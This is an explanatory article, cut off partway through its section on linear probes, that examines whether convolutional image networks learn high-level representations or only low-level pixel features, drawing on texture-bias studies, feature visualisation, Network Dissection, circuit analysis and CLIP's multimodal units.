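# Do convolutional networks learn high-level representations, or only low-level pixel features?

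## The question and how a convolutional network works

A convolutional network (CNN) is a neural network that assigns labels to images. Its first layer slides small learned filters over the image, computing a weighted sum of the pixel values at each position, and each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before. Researchers usually train these networks on photographs, and they disagree about whether the networks learn high-level representations or only low-level pixel features.

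Pictures of cats illustrate the disagreement. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues gave an ordinary photograph of a cat to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. The network's top answer was "tabby cat", with a probability of 71.1%, followed by grey fox at 17.3% and Siamese cat at 3.3%. But networks with the same training often fail to recognise drawings that a child names at once, including the cat sketches that the vision researcher Filip Piekniewski tried.

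A network that recognizes a photograph of a cat may fail on a cartoon of one. One explanation is that the network has learned to combine edges into parts and parts into whole animals, but ink drawings are unlike anything in its training. Another is that it has learned to recognize fur, which the cartoon lacks. Success on the photograph is consistent with both explanations, because a photographed cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. The debate is also hard to settle because it mixes three questions: what the network represents, what it uses to decide, and where in the network a mistake arises.

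### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. For simplicity, this example uses a single grid of brightness values from 0 (black) to 10 (white). A filter is a small grid of weights. The one in this example has three rows, each holding the weights −1, 0 and 1. The network places the filter over a patch of nine pixels, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the nine products.

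Suppose the patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, so that each row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 9. Each row then contributes (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 9) = 8, and the three rows add up to 24. On an even grey patch, the products cancel and the total is 0. A large total therefore indicates a vertical edge with its dark side on the left.

The network repeats this sum at every position in the image with the same nine weights. This operation, convolution, produces a new grid called a feature map, which records where the edge occurs. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give two reasons for building a network this way in their *Nature* review of deep learning. Neighbouring values in an image tend to be correlated and form distinctive local motifs, and a motif that can appear in one part of an image can appear anywhere else in it.

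The network then applies a nonlinearity, a simple function, to each total. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The table applies the example filter and then the ReLU to five patches.

| Patch | Pixels in each row | Total | After ReLU |
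|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, dark to bright | 1, 1, 9 | 24 | 24 |
| Even grey | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge, bright to dark | 9, 1, 1 | −24 | 0 |
| Thin dark line under the middle column | 9, 1, 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Thin dark line under the left column | 1, 9, 9 | 24 | 24 |

The thin lines are included because drawings consist largely of them. The filter doesn't respond when it is centered on a pen stroke, but one pixel to the right it responds as strongly as it does to the edge of a solid object. So an edge filter works on drawings too, and when a network fails to recognize a cartoon cat, the cause isn't a failure to detect edges in the first layer.

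A convolutional layer has many filters. Each filter's output channel is called a unit, and researchers inspect units to find out what a network detects. Each filter in the second layer takes all the first layer's feature maps as input. If the first layer has 64 units, a three-by-three filter in the second layer has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. With suitable weights, it can respond to a corner, where a vertical edge meets a horizontal one.

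The network pools between some of the convolutions. A typical pooling step takes a small block of a feature map, say four values of 0, 24, 0 and 3, and passes on only the largest. If the edge moves by one pixel but stays inside the block, the output does not change. LeCun and colleagues present this tolerance of small shifts and distortions as the purpose of pooling, since the positions of a motif's parts vary. Pooling also discards some information about position, which matters when asking whether a network represents how the parts of an object fit together.

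The last layer is a classifier. It computes a score for each class by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives. In an illustration by LeCun and colleagues, a photograph of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog, gets a score of 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian and 0.4 for white wolf. A function called softmax can turn these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probabilities cover a fixed list of classes, so the network cannot output "none of these", and even a screen of static gets a label. Researchers have trained most of these networks on ImageNet, a labelled collection of mostly photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, with separate ones for tabby and Siamese cats. Geirhos and colleagues had to map those classes onto 16 everyday categories before comparing networks with people. Anyone testing a network on cartoon cats must similarly decide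 which classes count as "cat".

Training sets the network's weights. The network labels a small batch of images, and a formula measures how far its scores are from the correct ones. An algorithm called backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to calculate how much the error would change if each weight increased slightly. Training adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with the next batch. According to LeCun and colleagues, convolutional networks trained this way on about a million images for the 2012 ImageNet competition almost halved the error rates of the best competing methods.

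The network learns its edge filters during training, without engineers designing them. The error formula measures only how well the network's output matches the label, so anything in the photographs that predicts the label can lower the error, whether it is a cat's outline or its fur.

### How much of the image a unit can respond to

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it at one position. It sets a limit on what the unit could possibly detect: a unit whose receptive field covers only an ear cannot respond to how the ears sit in relation to the tail. For a plain stack of layers, a recursion gives its width in pixels:

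r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1)), with r_0 = 1

Here r_l is the width of the receptive field at layer l, k_l is the width of that layer's filter, and s_1, s_2 and so on are the strides of the earlier layers. A stride is the number of positions a filter moves at each step. The starting value is 1 because a pixel covers only itself. In a network with three layers of three-by-three filters, all with stride 1, every stride product is 1. Each layer therefore adds 3 − 1 = 2 pixels, and the width grows from 1 to 3, 5 and then 7. A unit in the third layer covers a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, which is a very small part of a typical 224 × 224 input image.

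Strides greater than 1 make the receptive field grow faster, because neighbouring positions on the shrunken feature map are further apart in the original image. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) gives the calculation for Impala, a network for reinforcement learning (training by reward). A three-by-three filter gives a width of 3, and a three-by-three pooling step with stride 2 increases it to 5. After that, each three-by-three filter adds 4 pixels instead of 2, so the next two layers reach 9 and 13. After many such steps, the receptive field covers the whole image. A filter one pixel wide adds nothing to the receptive field, so an engineer can use such filters to keep the receptive field of a deep network as small as desired.

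Some networks have branches, or connections that skip layers, so several routes lead from the image to the same unit. For these networks, *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) computes the smallest and largest receptive fields over all the routes. The largest is the one that matters here because, according to *Size Matters* (2021), the receptive field is an upper bound on the size of the visual patterns a layer can detect.

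The theoretical receptive field is only an upper bound, and often a generous one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) starts with a simplified case, in which every filter weight equals one and there is no nonlinearity, and analyzes how strongly each input pixel affects the output. For the three-layer stack above, the numbers of routes from the input pixels to the output along one dimension are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. The middle nine pixels account for 361 of the 729 routes, or about half the total influence, though they make up less than a fifth of the patch. Trained filters do not have equal weights, so this example is an illustration, not a measurement of a working network. Still, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical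 imaging, cites the same line of work for the general point that the theoretical receptive field considerably overestimates the area that meaningfully contributes to the output.

A unit with a small receptive field therefore cannot respond to the global shape of an object (its whole outline and the arrangement of its parts), while a unit with a large one may or may not. A low-level feature is a property computable from a small neighbourhood of pixels, such as an edge, a colour or a spatial frequency (how quickly brightness alternates across the image). A high-level representation is an internal state that tracks an object or concept and stays stable when its pixels change greatly. The size of a unit's receptive field does not determine whether the feature it detects is low-level or high-level. For example, a unit that adds up the blueness of the entire picture has the largest possible receptive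 field but detects only a colour.

### Two accounts of what the layers learn

The best-known statement of the hierarchical view comes from the review by LeCun and colleagues. They write that features in the first layer typically represent edges at particular orientations and locations, and that the second layer typically detects motifs, which are particular arrangements of edges. The third layer may combine motifs into recognisable object parts, and the layers after it "would detect objects as combinations of these parts". The wording is more tentative for the later layers than for edges, but popular accounts rarely keep this caution.

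The review bases this statement on what recognition requires. Two Samoyeds in different poses and settings may share very little at the pixel level, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds may look nearly identical. The review argues that a classifier working directly on raw pixels could not separate the dog from the wolf while also grouping the two dogs together. A network that does both must have internal states that respond to small, relevant differences and ignore large, irrelevant ones. The review adds that a stack of layers suits natural images because they are hierarchies, in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects. It also reports that when a network and a monkey view the same picture, the network's high-level units explain half the variance in random sets of 160 neurons from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage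 of the visual system.

This argument shows that a successful network does more than compare pixels, but not that it represents the shapes of objects. A detector for a certain kind of white fur, wherever it appears in the picture, would also group the two Samoyeds and might separate them from the wolf. Half the variance in the monkey data is a substantial share, but that figure alone doesn't show which properties of the pictures both the network and the neurons respond to.

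*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) presents evidence for the opposing account. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the three-by-three filters in a ResNet-50 with filters one pixel wide, which limits the receptive field to a small patch of the image. Their network collects evidence for each class from every patch separately and averages it, ignoring where the patches are. It did well on ImageNet and resembled ordinary networks in several respects. From this they suggest that current networks "base their decisions on a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities". Geirhos and colleagues named the two positions. The shape hypothesis is that networks combine low-level features into increasingly complex shapes until they can identify the object. The texture hypothesis is that "object textures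 are more important than global object shapes for CNN object recognition", where texture means repeated surface detail whose statistics are preserved when patches of it are moved around.

The two accounts are less opposed than their names suggest. LeCun and colleagues describe what successive layers detect, whereas Brendel and Bethge describe what evidence the network uses to decide. A network could contain detectors for whole objects and still classify animals mostly by their fur. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, whom Geirhos and colleagues quote as a proponent of the shape hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine for its article *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that one can think of texture as shape at a fine scale. He also said that the architecture allows a network to combine local features into global patterns, but that training on standard images does not automatically make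 it do so. Brendel and Bethge likewise think networks rely on local evidence because the architecture, training procedure or task does not encourage them to use global patterns.

Researchers have not settled on either account. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning contours and parts visible within a small patch. They also conclude that newer architectures and training methods can substantially reduce this reliance. If they are right, both original hypotheses are partly wrong.

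In non-technical terms, the two sides also disagree about what counts as an explanation of a label. A network might give an image of random noise a 0.01% chance of being a baseball. If we brighten or darken each pixel very slightly, in whichever direction raises that estimate, the network becomes confident that the image shows a baseball, though a person would notice no change. One side holds that a very slight tendency in every pixel is a perfectly good explanation of this label. Critics reply that such an explanation is as complicated as the network's whole calculation, and that another small adjustment to the colours would produce an entirely different explanation. A person explaining why a picture shows a baseball would point to a round white field and curved rows of stitching. The same lines and curves would justify the label in other lighting and from another angle, and they make it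 possible to recognise a ball in an icon of a few strokes.

Defenders of the pixel explanation reply that the tiny changes may add up to a real image of a baseball, hidden by too much noise for people to see it. This can be tested, because noise reduction should then recover the ball. Critics think it much more likely that the procedure has found a weakness in the network.

### Three claims to keep apart

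People who say that convolutional networks learn "only pixel features" may mean any of three things, and evidence against one of them may not count against the others.

**(a) No unit represents anything above local patterns.** To refute this for a given network, tests would have to find a single unit that responds to an object across pictures that share few local details, such as a photograph, a silhouette and a line drawing of the same animal. The unit should also stop responding when an experimenter cuts the object into patches and shuffles them, since a detector of local patterns would keep responding. Responding to photographs of dogs is not enough, because the unit could be detecting fur. Claim (a) covers only individual units, so it could be true even if a layer represents an object through many units, none of which tracks the object alone.

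**(b) Mistakes start at the low-level stage.** The clearest support for this would be a pair of images that need different labels but produce the same activations in an early layer, because no later processing could tell them apart. A mistake that disappears when researchers retrain only the later layers would be evidence against it, provided the repair carries over to new images of the same kind. The early layers must then have passed on the information needed for the right answer.

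The cause of a mistake in the image does not show where in the network the mistake arises. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues likened classifiers that fail on such images to a Potemkin village. The alteration is a low-level change to the pixels, but its effect may be slight in the first layers and grow through the later ones, so that the error appears only late in the network. When a network labels a leopard-print sofa as a big cat, the early filters are right to respond to the spots, which are in the picture, and the mistake arises in later layers.

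**(c) Networks cannot recognise abstracted depictions.** Taken literally, this claim covers every convolutional network, so a single one that reliably labelled unfamiliar sketches and cartoons would refute it, whatever its training. People usually mean the weaker claim that networks trained on photographs fail on drawings. A network trained only on photographs that labelled drawings about as well as people do would count against that. Low scores are harder to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings, but they also noted that networks cope badly with any large change in image statistics. A network might fail on a drawing because it has learned nothing about shape, or because the drawing is so unlike its training images that it does not use what it has learned about shape.

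### Representing a feature and using it

A network represents a feature if one can read the feature from its internal activations. It uses the feature if changing those activations changes the network's answer. An invented example with two units shows that a network can represent a feature without using it.

Suppose that the last layer before the classifier contains an ear unit, which is active (value 1) whenever a picture contains two pointed ears on a round head, whether in a photograph or a drawing, and a fur unit, which is active for fur. Training on photographs has produced this rule:

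cat score = 0.1 × ear unit + 2 × fur unit

A photo of a cat activates both units and scores 2.1 for the class "cat", while a cartoon cat activates only the ear unit and scores 0.1. If the white paper behind the cartoon gives the class "envelope" a score of 0.5, the network classifies the image as an envelope.

Someone who inspected the ear unit would find that it detects cats' heads very well across styles of depiction. Researchers could also detect the ears easily with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to test what information can be read from them. Both findings would be correct, but neither would show that the network hardly relies on ears. Learning that requires changing a unit's activation and measuring the effect on the score. Setting the ear unit to zero lowers the photographed cat's score from 2.1 to 2.0, while setting the fur unit to zero lowers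 it to 0.1.

In this network, claim (a) is false because the ear unit responds to an arrangement of parts rather than a local pattern. Claim (b) is also false, at least for the cartoon, because everything before the classifier worked correctly and the mistake comes from one badly chosen weight. Yet the network fails on the cartoon as the weaker version of (c) predicts. If the weight on the ear unit is raised from 0.1 to 1, the cartoon scores 1.0, which is enough to beat the envelope and get the right label.

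## What individual units respond to, layer by layer

To find out what a unit detects, a researcher can run thousands of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. But if the top nine images all show dogs on lawns, the unit may be detecting dogs, fur or grass. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, narrowed this down by working out which pixels in each image had caused the activation.

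### Projecting activations back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, ran an image through it and picked one activation in one layer. They set all other activations in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse until they reached the pixels. Pooling is hard to reverse because it passes on only the largest value in each block, so they recorded where each largest value had been. If a 24 came from the second of four positions, it returns to that position, and the other three get zeros. A ReLU then sets any negative numbers to zero, and the original filter, flipped vertically and horizontally, spreads each value over the positions in the layer below that contributed to it.

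They did this for the nine strongest activations of a random selection of units, using images from outside the training set. In layer 2, the projections showed corners and other combinations of edges and colours. In layer 3, they showed textures, such as mesh patterns, and text. Layer 4 units were more class-specific, with some responding to dog faces and others to birds' legs. Layer 5 units responded to entire objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The images that most strongly activated one layer 5 unit seemed unrelated, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

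This sequence fits the hierarchical account closely, but the projections depend on the input image as well as the unit. Zeiler and Fergus point out that each projection resembles a small piece of the image, because the positions recorded during pooling come from that image. A projection may look like a dog partly because the photograph contained one. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) tried the method on a network without max-pooling, which has no positions to record, and got no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) adds that the interpretation is subjective, since it usually relies on the inventors of a method examining their own pictures.

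Zeiler and Fergus also ran two tests that depend less on a viewer's judgment. When they slid a grey square across an image, the unit's activity fell sharply whenever the square covered the structure visible in the projection. They also took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, masked the same part of the face in each, and measured how consistently the activations changed from dog to dog. Lower scores mean more consistent changes. In layer 5 the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. The network therefore registers a dog's left eye similarly across dogs, at least in these five pictures. However, an eye is small enough to count as local shape, so the result is evidence for detectors of parts but provides little evidence about whether the network represents the arrangement of the whole face.

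### Generating an image that activates a unit

Feature visualisation does without photographs and creates an image for the unit. It uses the same calculus as training, but holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The procedure starts from random noise, runs it through the network and reads off the activation of the chosen unit. Backpropagation then gives the slope of that activation with respect to every pixel, and the procedure moves each pixel a small step uphill:

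x_new = x + η × (∂a/∂x)

Here x is the image, a is the unit's activation and η is the size of the step. This is gradient ascent, and after many repetitions the image activates the unit strongly.

Without further constraints, the result tends to look like static. Researchers therefore add regularisers, which are rules that favour more natural images. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* lists the common ones. The procedure can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that a pattern survives only if it works in more than one exact position. It can penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses fine-grained noise. It can also restrict the search to images that a separate generative network can produce.

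The best-known results come from *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert about GoogLeNet, a convolutional network also called InceptionV1. According to Google Research's short summary of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), GoogLeNet detects edges first, then textures, then patterns, then object parts, and builds each kind of feature from the previous one.

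The regularisers weaken this evidence. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* observes that researchers have tuned them step by step until the images made sense to people, and that much of the tuning aims to remove high-frequency patterns, such as very fine stripes, to which units often respond strongly. Units would respond to such stripes if networks relied on patterns people can barely see, so a method that filters the stripes out cannot provide evidence against that view.

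Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, criticised feature visualisation more broadly. They first showed that someone with access to a network can modify it so that its visualisations show any chosen image, such as the Mona Lisa, while its ImageNet accuracy hardly changes. Few researchers need to worry about sabotage, but the demonstration proves that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

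They then checked whether this happens in an unmodified InceptionV1. For units in the last layer, each of which stands for one class, they compared the activations that visualisations and photographs produce throughout the network. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, so a cat visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthetic image can have odd colours and still show a cat, but the mismatch extends into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

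Their third argument is mathematical. A visualisation approximates the image that activates a unit most, and a function's maximum gives very little information about the rest of the function. Two units could both reach their maximum on the same picture of a dog's face, even if one also responds quite strongly to any furry surface and the other responds only to dogs' faces. Their visualisations would be identical. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, even knowing both the maximum and the minimum does not guarantee a correct prediction of which of the two the response to a new image will be closer to.

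This objection is serious for the debate about texture, because the two sides disagree about precisely these two imaginary units. Geirhos and colleagues advise using the method to find hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with real images. Their experiment on the unmodified network covers only last-layer units, so it doesn't directly test visualisations of early-layer units such as curve detectors.

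### Counting detectors with Network Dissection

Pictures of units also make selective reporting easy, since a researcher with hundreds of units can print the dozen that look best. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead scored every unit in a layer. They assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels.

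They ran all the images through a network and found, for each unit, the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image and kept only the region above that level. If M is this region and L is the region that the labels assign to a concept, the score is the intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums count pixels across the images. Suppose a unit highlights 1,000 pixels in total, the labels mark 3,000 pixels as dog, and 400 pixels belong to both regions. The union contains 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and they name it after the concept that gives that score.

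This is a lenient standard. If the two regions are the same size, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough. But a region scattered at random over 0.5% of positions would score no more than about 0.005, so the cut-off is at least eight times the score expected by chance for any one concept. With 1,197 concepts to choose from, some units might still match one by luck.

Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction in a layer's activations is likely to match some concept. They replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixing was a rotation, which later layers could undo exactly, so it destroyed no information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did, so the matches are a product of training rather than something any direction would show. The test also shows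 that a layer can be equally useful for classification whether or not its individual units match concepts that people have names for.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, counts the units of each type in a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The table includes only units whose description human raters accepted.

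| Type of unit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable, out of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

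Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 interpretable units in layer 1 but only 35 of the 194 in layer 5, where most are object detectors. This is the best quantitative support that inspecting units has produced for the hierarchical view. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later found a similar order in VGG-16, a deeper network also trained on scenes. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier, so the number of kinds of part peaks before the number of kinds of object.

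A first-layer filter in AlexNet covers only 11 × 11 pixels, which usually contain nothing close to a whole object. The two "object" units in layer 1 must therefore be responding to a local pattern that often accompanies an object, as a certain blue accompanies the sky. The label "object" can also be misleading in layer 5, where the receptive field is too large to reveal the error. The score measures whether a unit is active in the right places, so a unit that detects dog fur can be labelled a dog detector. In one case, raters described a layer 4 unit as a detector of windows, while the automatic method labelled it "chequered", which is a texture. The images that activated it were consistent with both descriptions.

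The list of concepts also restricts the results, because a unit that detects something outside the list scores badly. Training strongly affects which detectors a network develops. Bau and colleagues found more detectors of high-level concepts in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on ImageNet. Networks trained without human labels, for example by adding colour to black-and-white photographs, developed many texture detectors and few object detectors.

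### A car detector and its inputs

If a unit's activations alone may not show whether it detects cars or shiny metal, its weights might. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) followed the connections between units in InceptionV1 and described small groups of connected units, called circuits. In one example, a unit in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer, detects cars. Its inputs from the previous layer include units for windows, car bodies and wheels, and its filter has a separate grid of weights for each. These grids favour windows at the top of the filter's area and wheels at the bottom.

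A simplified example with invented weights shows why this matters. Suppose the filter is three positions high and three wide. Its grid for the window unit has the weight 1 along the top row, 0 along the middle and −1 along the bottom. Its grid for the wheel unit has −1 along the top, 0 along the middle and 1 along the bottom. An upright car has windows at all three top positions and wheels at two bottom positions, so its total is 3 + 2 = 5. An upside-down car gives −3 − 2 = −5, which the ReLU changes to 0. If the windows and wheels are all in the top row, the total is 3 − 2 = 1. The filter therefore responds to the arrangement of the parts as well as to their presence, unlike a detector of shiny metal.

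Olah and colleagues found a more elaborate arrangement for dogs' heads. Across several layers, InceptionV1 has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later units combine the two sets and respond to a head facing either way. The network could have used something much simpler, such as a unit that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any order, and Olah and colleagues were surprised that it didn't. The circuit still takes fur as an input, so it uses both texture and arrangement. The diagram alone does not show how well it would work on a drawing of a dog without fur.

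The evidence for such interpretations is strongest for curve detectors, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues offer seven lines of evidence for them, including tests with artificial curves and rotated photographs, and the weights themselves. *Curve Circuits* (2021) then set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm inferred from InceptionV1. The artificial units approximated the learned ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations, which would be hard to explain if the interpretation were wrong.

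But a curve is a fairly low-level feature, and the car and dog circuits had not passed an equivalent test when *Zoom In* appeared. The paper described its evidence that the same features form in different networks as anecdotal. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG and a ResNet as well as InceptionV1, but they did not claim the same for the car detector. They also note that people lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that correlates highly with an object.

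### Units with several meanings

In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over a number of units that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in one unit. Another unit responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, which have no obvious visual property in common. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. This works as long as the features that share units seldom occur in the same picture.

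Superposition is a problem when inspecting units one at a time. A unit's top nine images might all show cats even though the unit also responds to cars. Also, even if no single unit detects a cat's whole body, the network may still represent the body through a combination of units.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the separate features. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of feature directions:

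x ≈ b + f_1 × d_1 + f_2 × d_2 + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, meaning a particular combination of units. Each f is the strength of that feature in the current image, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the strengths, so the autoencoder reconstructs each activation from few features.

Suppose cats activate unit A, dogs activate unit B, and cars activate both. When both units have the value 1, the picture could contain a car, or a cat and a dog. A cat plus a dog requires a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2, while a car requires only √2, or about 1.41, the length of the diagonal between A and B. The penalty is therefore lower for the car. Two units can represent three features in this way, provided that cats and dogs rarely appear together.

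*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the first five layers, which *Zoom In* had studied most closely. The curve detectors found in *Zoom In* had gaps, with no unit for curves at certain orientations. The autoencoder found features that fill several of these gaps, so the network does detect those curves, through combinations of units. Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors, with a double-curve feature left over. When she increased the penalty, the leftover feature shrank and the two ordinary ones grew, which suggests that the leftover feature was an artifact of the autoencoder.

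Another of her examples concerns texture. One unit had seemed to detect boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a separate detector for boundaries with fur. At least in that case, inspecting the single unit had mixed up a contour and a texture that the network represents separately.

Gorton describes the work as a very early report that offers examples without a systematic count. Her main results concern early layers, where few people doubt that units detect local features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends the approach with autoencoders that limit how many features can be active at once to a fixed number, and presents examples of superposition across layers. It concludes that understanding InceptionV1 as a whole needs more work, including automated methods of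 interpreting the features. Sparse autoencoders therefore answer the objection about mixed units in principle, but these studies do not yet provide a reliable count of object features in the late layers.

### One unit for a photograph, a drawing and a word

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a version of CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The image network in this version is an enlarged ResNet-50, which is convolutional. Unit 244 in its penultimate layer responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, comics and drawings of Spider-Man, spider-themed icons, and an image of the written word "spider".

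A photograph of a spider and the six letters of its name share almost no local details, so unit 244, which responds to both, counts as a high-level representation. This is strong evidence against the claim that no unit in a convolutional network represents anything above local patterns, but weaker evidence about global shape. OpenAI describes CLIP's units as extreme examples of units that respond to several distinct cases, and unit 244 could in principle combine separate detectors for webbing, thin legs and the letters. Testing it on a Spider-Man drawing with the patches shuffled would help to decide whether it does.

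For comparison, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes unit 483 of InceptionV1, a general detector of people that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. The first section's invented network failed on a cartoon cat because its classifier gave too little weight to a working ear unit. Unit 483 suggests a different kind of failure, in which the detector itself doesn't carry over from photographs to drawings. InceptionV1 and the caption-trained network are both convolutional, so convolution itself can't explain the contrast between them. Training on captions is a plausible reason, since people use the word "spider" for photographs and drawings alike, but the two networks also differ in size, architecture and training images.

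CLIP's abstract units can also cause mistakes. A unit that Goh and colleagues associate with finance responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". By adding those characters to a picture of a dog, they could make the system classify the dog as a piggy bank. According to OpenAI, handwritten text in a photograph often has a similar effect, so the attack needs only pen and paper. These mistakes are almost the reverse of low-level errors, because the early layers preserve the writing well enough for later layers to recognize it. The error arises when a late unit treats a symbol and the thing it stands for as the same evidence.

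The study also suggests that a network can represent something without having a unit for it. CLIP can often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They believe the information exists as a direction in the network's activations or in some more complex form, which a linear probe might find but inspecting single units would not.

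### Whether the network uses what its units detect

None of these methods measures a unit's effect on the label, and a strong response doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. When Zeiler and Fergus moved their grey square over a photograph of a car, the strongest layer 5 feature map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the label depended on a dog.

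Researchers can test how much a unit matters by removing it, but they initially disagreed about whether highly selective units are important. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicts its importance for overall accuracy, and warned that analysing highly selective units may be misleading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because removing a unit that matters greatly for one class out of hundreds may barely change the average. It found that selective units are crucial for recognising specific classes.

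In 2020, Bau and colleagues set the output of chosen units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to zero, without retraining, and tested how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from all other scenes. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Units left in the layer, out of 512 | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% |
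| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for the other classes. Removing a class's own 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, close to chance. Bau and colleagues chose the important units using the training images and measured the effect on different images, so the result doesn't come from picking units that happened to matter for the test.

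Network Dissection labels the four most important units for ski resorts as detectors of snow, mountains, trees and houses. Removing them lowers the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 17 percentage points, which shows that the network uses these units but doesn't confirm their labels. The drop would be the same if the "snow" unit actually detected a smooth white texture, and the experiment would then show that the network relies on that texture.

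## What can be read out of each layer

Inspecting units one at a time misses anything that a network stores across many units, as CLIP seems to do with San Francisco. A linear probe reads a whole layer at once. Researchers freeze a trained network, run labelled images through it, record the activations of one layer, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from those activations. For a layer with activations h_1, h_2 and so on, the probe gives each class c the score

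score_c = b_c + w_c1 × h_1 + w_c2 × h_2 + …

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The network's own last layer does the same kind of calculation, so a probe tests whether the information is already in a form that a final classifier could use.

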